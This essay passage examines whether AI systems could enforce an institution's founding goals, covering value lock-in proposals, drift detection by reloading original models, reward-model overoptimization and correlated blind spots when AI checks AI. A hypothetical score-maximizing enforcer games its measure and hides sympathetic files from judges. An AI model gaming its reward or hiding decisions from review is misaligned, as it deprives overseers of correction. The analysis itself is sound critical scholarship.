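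An institution could instead store its purpose in a mind. This might be a digital copy of a founder's brain, but Finnveden and colleagues expect newly designed AI systems to come sooner. Such a system could spend a long time asking the founders how they would want it to treat many kinds of borderline cases. It could end up with a strong understanding of what the institution is for and enough data about the founders to predict their views on questions nobody had asked them. It would then move the speed limit when the school moved, knowing that the town council cared about the children and not about one particular street.

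Computers can also preserve such a mind almost perfectly. Suppose damage has a 1 percent chance of flipping a particular bit in any one copy. An institution that keeps three copies and uses the majority value gets that bit wrong only if at least two copies fail, which has a probability of about 0.03 percent. With five copies, the probability is about 0.001 percent. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them far apart.

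A mind that learns is harder to preserve, because new experiences could change its values even if the hardware never fails. For difficult cases, Finnveden and colleagues would have the institution start a fresh copy of the original mind and tell it only what it needed to know. The institution could also brief several copies in different ways and have them discuss the answer. Other systems would handle routine work, supervised by systems that had learned less and whose values were therefore less likely to change.

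They suggest three signs of drift. A later version of the system may have a goal that plainly contradicts the values the original stated. An earlier version, given a fair summary of the later version's reasoning, may confidently conclude that the later version has broken a rule that was meant to have no exceptions. Or the verdict may depend on something the system classifies as irrelevant, such as the order in which it received the arguments.

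The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, applies the idea to a constitution. A government would train an AI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then give the AI the power to do so, for example by making police and military robots defer to it in disputes. The government would store copies of the AI in several places and periodically reload the original to check whether later versions still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to consulting the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton directly instead of relying on the Supreme Court. His summary of the paper, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, adds that the ghosts' views would be "decisive".

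If this worked, it would remove much of what the sociologists blamed for displacement, such as officials' concern for their positions and pensions. Finnveden and colleagues point out that nearly all people have other desires, such as for survival or status, which a designer might be able to leave out of a machine. Policy drift would also stop, because the enforcer would adjust the rule as soon as it stopped serving the goal.

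### What its authors doubt

Finnveden and colleagues argue mostly about what would be feasible, not about what anyone will do. They consider their claims about storing information and resisting outside threats solid. They are less certain that developers could give an AI the intended goal and keep it there, although they think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate whatever internal drift it wanted to. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they admit that they can't identify and exclude every source of drift. MacAskill is not very confident that such institutions will come about.

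Neither work recommends freezing today's values. Finnveden and colleagues say that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe. They find it more plausible that an institution should resist every change except those from a few approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection.

When the original mind cannot judge a case clearly, they write, a sufficiently conservative institution could keep its systems away from any facts or arguments that led copies of that mind to disagree, and settle for a second-best option that was at least not catastrophic. It could also stop investigating philosophical questions or, in the extreme, halt technological and social change so that no unfamiliar cases arose.

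Finnveden and colleagues offer this as an extreme option, and they hope few institutions would refuse to do philosophy. But it would often be goal displacement in its own right. Imagine a traffic authority that forbade the school to move so that its founding speed limit would never become ambiguous. It would still know perfectly well that the limit was for the children. It would simply have put the clarity of its instructions ahead of their education, and perhaps of their safety. (For some goals, such as a permanent ban on a weapon, stopping change might really serve the purpose.)

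### The argument against

The skeptic's argument has four premises:

1. An enforcer can pursue a founding goal only through a stand-in, such as a rule, a measure or a trained model of the purpose.
2. Stand-ins come apart from the goal when someone optimizes them or when circumstances change.
3. Human enforcers partly repair the gap through discretion, delay and refusal.
4. Automation removes that repair and adds speed, scale and uniformity.

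If all four claims are true, a machine will displace a founding goal more than people would. The claims about stand-ins also apply to human officials, so they cannot show on their own that machines are worse. That depends on how much displacement people correct and how much of that correction a machine would prevent.

### Is an understanding of the purpose a stand-in?

A defender of automated enforcement could deny that the system's stored understanding of the founders' goals is a proxy for those goals. A ticket count is a crude measure of safety, but a system that understands why the founders wanted safety is in the same position as a conscientious police officer. The officer also has only her own understanding to rely on, and it would be odd to call that a proxy.

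The comparison with the officer is fair, but it doesn't refute the premise, since her understanding can be wrong too. Founders cannot put a goal directly into a machine. They can give it texts, examples and corrections, and developers can reward the answers the founders approve. Broad principles need much of this guidance. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, as Shany notes in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, also defines terms, ranks priorities and gives many examples of choices. A system could agree with its founders about every example and still differ from them about the next case. And where the founders never agreed among themselves, as with the American antipoverty law of 1964, a system that gives a clear answer has made a choice they avoided.

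Even a rule that sounds exact can need a substitute when its enforcement is automated. Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026), in *Inside Baseball*, studied how Major League Baseball automated one of the umpire's jobs, judging whether a pitch passed through the strike zone. The rulebook defines this zone by home plate and the batter's body. The league's system tracks the ball with 12 high-speed cameras, but settling how to use it still took seven years. In practice the zone had always been a mixture of the rulebook and umpires' decisions, so the league first had to decide which zone the machine should enforce. The version that reached the major leagues in 2025 enforced a zone that differs from the rulebook's, but fans still praised its calls as correct.

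Wang and colleagues conclude that such a system is better understood as the rule itself than as an approximation of it. This may be harmless in baseball, because the league can change the strike zone again. It would be a bigger problem for founders who wanted a permanent rule, because whatever rule the engineers had settled on would bind their successors.

### Do stand-ins have to fail?

Stand-ins tend to diverge from the goals they represent, but not always, and many work for a long time. English hospitals did shorten their waiting times, and nobody has found a way to fake meeting the US Senate's minimum age of thirty. A stored mind should do better than most stand-ins because it can apply the same goal differently when the facts change.

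If the stored mind only judges cases that people bring to it, it is not searching for high scores. But Finnveden and colleagues also want working systems to do what a careful review by the original would recommend. If a working system searches through thousands of policies for the one with the highest predicted approval, predicted approval becomes a reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment with reward models suggests that it would become a worse guide as the system searched more extensively.

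Changed circumstances can affect a goal's meaning as well as its results. Suppose the founders wanted to protect "children on the way to school", and a century later most children study at home and meet twice a week in a neighbor's living room. The original mind has to learn about this arrangement before it can decide whether the neighbor's street should have a speed limit, and its answer might depend on which summary it gets. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge the problem of distinguishing drift from a proper response to new information, and say the answer depends on the goal.

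### How much do people repair?

Besides using loopholes, as the veterans' doctors did, officials can make up for a rule's flaws by acting slowly. A caseworker who leaves a doubtful demand for repayment at the bottom of the pile gives the claimant time to find her payslips. Officials can also refuse outright, which may force someone more senior to reconsider.

Discretion can also do great harm. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) calls discretion in enforcement a "deep structural vulnerability", because an agency's choice of which violations to pursue may reflect political influence, ideology or self-interest. *Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI should follow, treats predictable and impersonal enforcement as valuable whether or not each statute is just. It argues that an AI that adapted to local preferences would help automate bribery and favoritism in places where people regard them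 as ordinary ways to get things done. Delay is no safer, since Blau's investigators put off their hardest cases to meet a quota.

People also failed to correct the problem in several of the best-known disasters. Colleen Taylor's warnings did not stop Robodebt, and Dutch judges kept to the harsh reading of the childcare law for years.

So the premise is true only in its modest form, that people *partly* repair the gap. Whether this helps on balance depends on how often a rule misfires. In an invented example, a rule gives the wrong result in 5 percent of cases. Officials with discretion correct half of these mistakes, but also spoil 3 percent of the cases that the rule would have decided correctly. Their error rate is

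2.5% + 0.03 × 95% ≈ 5.4%,

slightly worse than following the rule. Now suppose the rule has aged and misfires in 20 percent of cases. The same officials get

10% + 0.03 × 80% = 12.4%

wrong, compared with 20 percent for strict enforcement. Discretion now helps, which matters for founding goals in particular, because founders intend their rules to grow old.

The calculation assumes that officials correct the same share of mistakes as the rule ages. They may not if they have grown used to the mistakes or fear criticism. An office can also apply a rule uniformly without applying it literally, by granting the same exception to everyone in the same situation and recording it. That would satisfy much of what *Position* asks for.

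### What automation removes

The people who design an automated system partly determine whether it removes this repair. In baseball, the league tried letting the machine make every call but settled on a system in which umpires call each pitch and the machine decides the calls that teams challenge. A team can keep challenging until it has lost two challenges in a game. In a 2024 league survey described by Wang and colleagues, 54 percent of players and coaches preferred challenges, 38 percent preferred human umpires alone and 8 percent preferred full automation. Among fans, the figures were 47, 30 and 23 percent. The survey doesn't show which arrangement best serves the purpose of the strike zone, but the challenge system shows that an institution can automate a correction without automating every decision. Here, however, the machine corrects the person, while most of the repair discussed above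 works the other way around.

Developers might also train a machine to refuse some requests. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the California Law Review, highlights a passage in Claude's constitution that instructs the model not to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks it to. The passage compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters.

But refusal by many copies of one model differs from refusal by many people because the copies may all react in the same way. If each of 100 officials independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing an unjust order, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 percent, and one refusal may be enough to alert a court or a newspaper. If 100 copies of a model all react in the same way, the chance of any refusal stays at 5 percent. This uniformity can also help. If good training raised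 the chance of refusal to 95 percent, every copy would most likely refuse, while about five of 100 equally principled officials would be expected to obey.

The speed of automated decisions increases the harm from a bad rule mainly by letting an agency make many more of them. If a computer decides the same 10,000 cases a day that 250 officials would have decided, it harms no more people, except those whom some official would have let off. But suppose a mistake takes 60 days to reach someone who can fix it. An office that makes 40 wrong decisions a day will have made 2,400 by then. If automation lets it take on a hundred times as many cases at the same error rate, it will have made 240,000.

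Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, explain why checking might fall behind. They expect AI to take over tasks whose results people can measure, however complex or prestigious the work. In their model, an organization automates a task when a machine can do it for less than a person's wage, but can check the result only if checking costs less than the organization is willing to spend. The cost of checking rises with the checker's wage and the time it takes to learn whether the result was right, and falls with the checker's experience.

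Suppose machines can cheaply do 60 percent of an agency's tasks, and the agency can afford to check 50 percent. Catalini and colleagues call the difference, here ten percentage points, the measurability gap. If computing gets cheaper and the machines' share rises to 90 percent while people can still check only half, the gap grows to 40 points. In enforcement, the tasks closest to the agency's purpose are likely to fall in the gap. It may take years of accident records to show whether a street has become safer, while a clerk can check a license plate in seconds.

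Proponents of this argument also expect fewer people to be able to check automated decisions. People learn to recognize wrong decisions by handling many routine claims, so an agency that automates those claims may eventually have nobody experienced enough to review the difficult ones.

This is a theoretical model, and some of its most pessimistic results follow directly from its assumptions. For example, Catalini and colleagues assume that AI systems drift from human intentions in proportion to the measurability gap. They also describe ways to limit the damage, such as tools that make a system's behavior easier to inspect, simulated practice for new staff, and systems that act more cautiously when oversight is weak. The model is better evidence that agencies should budget for checking than that checking must fail.

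Automated enforcement may also make people complacent. *Lecture I* (2024), on government by algorithm, warns that perfect enforcement encourages the illusion that a society can settle on the right norms, build a system to apply them and "then forget about governance". Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI's capacity for enforcement to strengthen rule-of-law institutions in some ways and undermine them in others. He thinks legal doctrine could become more centralized and brittle, but also easier for AI systems to shape.

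Automation therefore removes repair unless someone builds an appeal, a referral or a right to refuse into the system and pays for the people who make it work. The skeptic's conclusion holds for an agency that skips this work, and it gets stronger as the founding rule ages.

### Can the original tell that the purpose is lost?

The main safeguard in the optimistic proposals is reloading the original mind, which can show that a later version has departed from it. This is useful if the original was right, but the check cannot establish that it was.

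The founders of the traffic authority might train their system on 500 cases, all of them in clear weather. In every case, the slower car was the safer one, so the system learns to treat slow cars as safe. Decades later, a driver goes 20 in thick fog as school lets out, and the system classifies him as safe. The authority reloads the original system and tests it on the same case, and it gives the same answer. Repeating the comparison will never reveal the error, because both versions treat slow cars as safe.

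Keeping more copies would not help. The majority vote among three copies reduced a 1 percent error to 0.03 percent only because the copies failed independently. If there is a 1 percent chance that training gave every copy the same misunderstanding, there is still a 1 percent chance that they will all vote for it. Catalini and colleagues similarly argue that using AI to check AI is cheap, but that a checker with the same design as the system it checks is likely to share its blind spots, which creates false confidence. Briefing the copies differently, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest, would expose some errors that depend on how a case is presented, but not a misunderstanding that persists however the case is presented.

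The check can also raise a false alarm. A working system given accident reports from foggy days may start stopping drivers who go 20. The original, without those reports, may flag these stops because the drivers are obeying the limit. Finnveden and colleagues could reply that the institution should give the original the reports too. This is sensible, but someone has to decide which facts the original needs, and that choice may determine the result of the check.

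In 1791, two years after the Constitution took effect, Hamilton defended his proposal for a national bank as constitutional, while Madison argued in the House that it was not. As president in 1816, Madison signed a law creating a second national bank, having accepted that years of practice had settled the constitutional question. Copies of the two men made in 1791 would have given opposite answers about the bank. A system that compared the Madison of 1816 with his 1791 copy would have reported drift, although many people would say that he had learned something.

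To find out whether it has lost its purpose, an institution needs evidence other than copies of its original goal. The traffic authority could count injured children, ask parents what they see at the crossing and investigate accidents on streets where every driver obeyed the law. Unlike another copy, this evidence can contradict the original, though it is imperfect too.

### Balchen's application

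In June 1931, the Department of Labor refused Bernt Balchen his citizenship papers because his work in Antarctica had interrupted his five years of residence. Suppose the department had used a machine to apply the residence rule.

A rules engine would have rejected his application because the dates showed an absence of more than a year, and its programmers would not have included a field for polar expeditions. If they had listed Little America as American territory, the engine would have accepted the application, but the programmers would then have settled an international question that the naturalization bureau had declined to decide.

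A system trained to maximize a score could have approved or refused Balchen, depending on how it was scored. If it earned points for decisions that survived review by the department's lawyers, it would probably have refused him, because the statute was against him. If it lost points whenever a judge granted citizenship over the department's objection, it might have learned to approve sympathetic applicants, or to leave their files open so that no judge saw them. If it earned points for closed files, it would have given whichever answer was quicker. Balchen's ties to the United States would have mattered only to the extent that they affected the score.

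A system that understood the purpose would have had the hardest decision. The residence rule presumably exists to ensure that new citizens have made their home in the country, and Balchen, who spent his absence on an American expedition, seems to have done so. But Congress had tightened the wording in 1929, apparently to stop officials from making allowances for long absences. The system should therefore have refused the papers, told Balchen that he could take his case to a judge, and reported to Congress that the rule was excluding people it probably wasn't meant to exclude. Granting the papers would have served the rule's purpose, but the system would have taken over a decision that belonged to someone else. Current models might well refuse the papers and omit the rest, since Katz and Zamir found that models largely disregarded justice when told to follow the law.

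On the immediate question, the best machine would have done what the department did. Balchen got his citizenship that November because a judge outside the department could decide differently. Automating the department would have removed that remedy only if the court had used the same system too.

### Which causes of displacement would remain

The table's entries are judgments about whether each cause of displacement disappears, persists or grows under each kind of enforcer, compared with a human office. They cover only the enforcer. The ministers and managers in charge of a machine still have careers, and Robodebt shows that their career interests can cause displacement even though the machine has none.

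| Cause of displacement | Rules engine | Trained to maximize a score | Trained to apply the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career incentives | Goes | Stays: the training reward takes their place | Goes, unless training rewards something similar, such as avoiding blame |
| Attachment to rules | Goes, though the engine is just as strict | Goes: a rule matters only if it affects the score | Goes as a feeling, but instructions can produce the same literalism |
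| Categorization | Grows: facts without a field disappear | Stays: the system uses only the facts that help its score | Goes where the file contains the relevant facts |
| Imperfect measures | Stays: the engine repeats errors but does not search for more | Grows: the system searches for whatever the measure gets wrong | Stays: the founders' or raters' approval is also a proxy |
| Gaming | Grows: people can learn a fixed rule and share ways around it | Grows: the system can game its own measure | Stays: the system can catch some schemes, but people can learn what persuades it |
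| Changed circumstances | Grows: nobody makes exceptions or notices the need for them | Stays: retraining follows the score, whether or not the score still fits | Goes if the system may adapt the rule; grows if it must defer to an outdated original |
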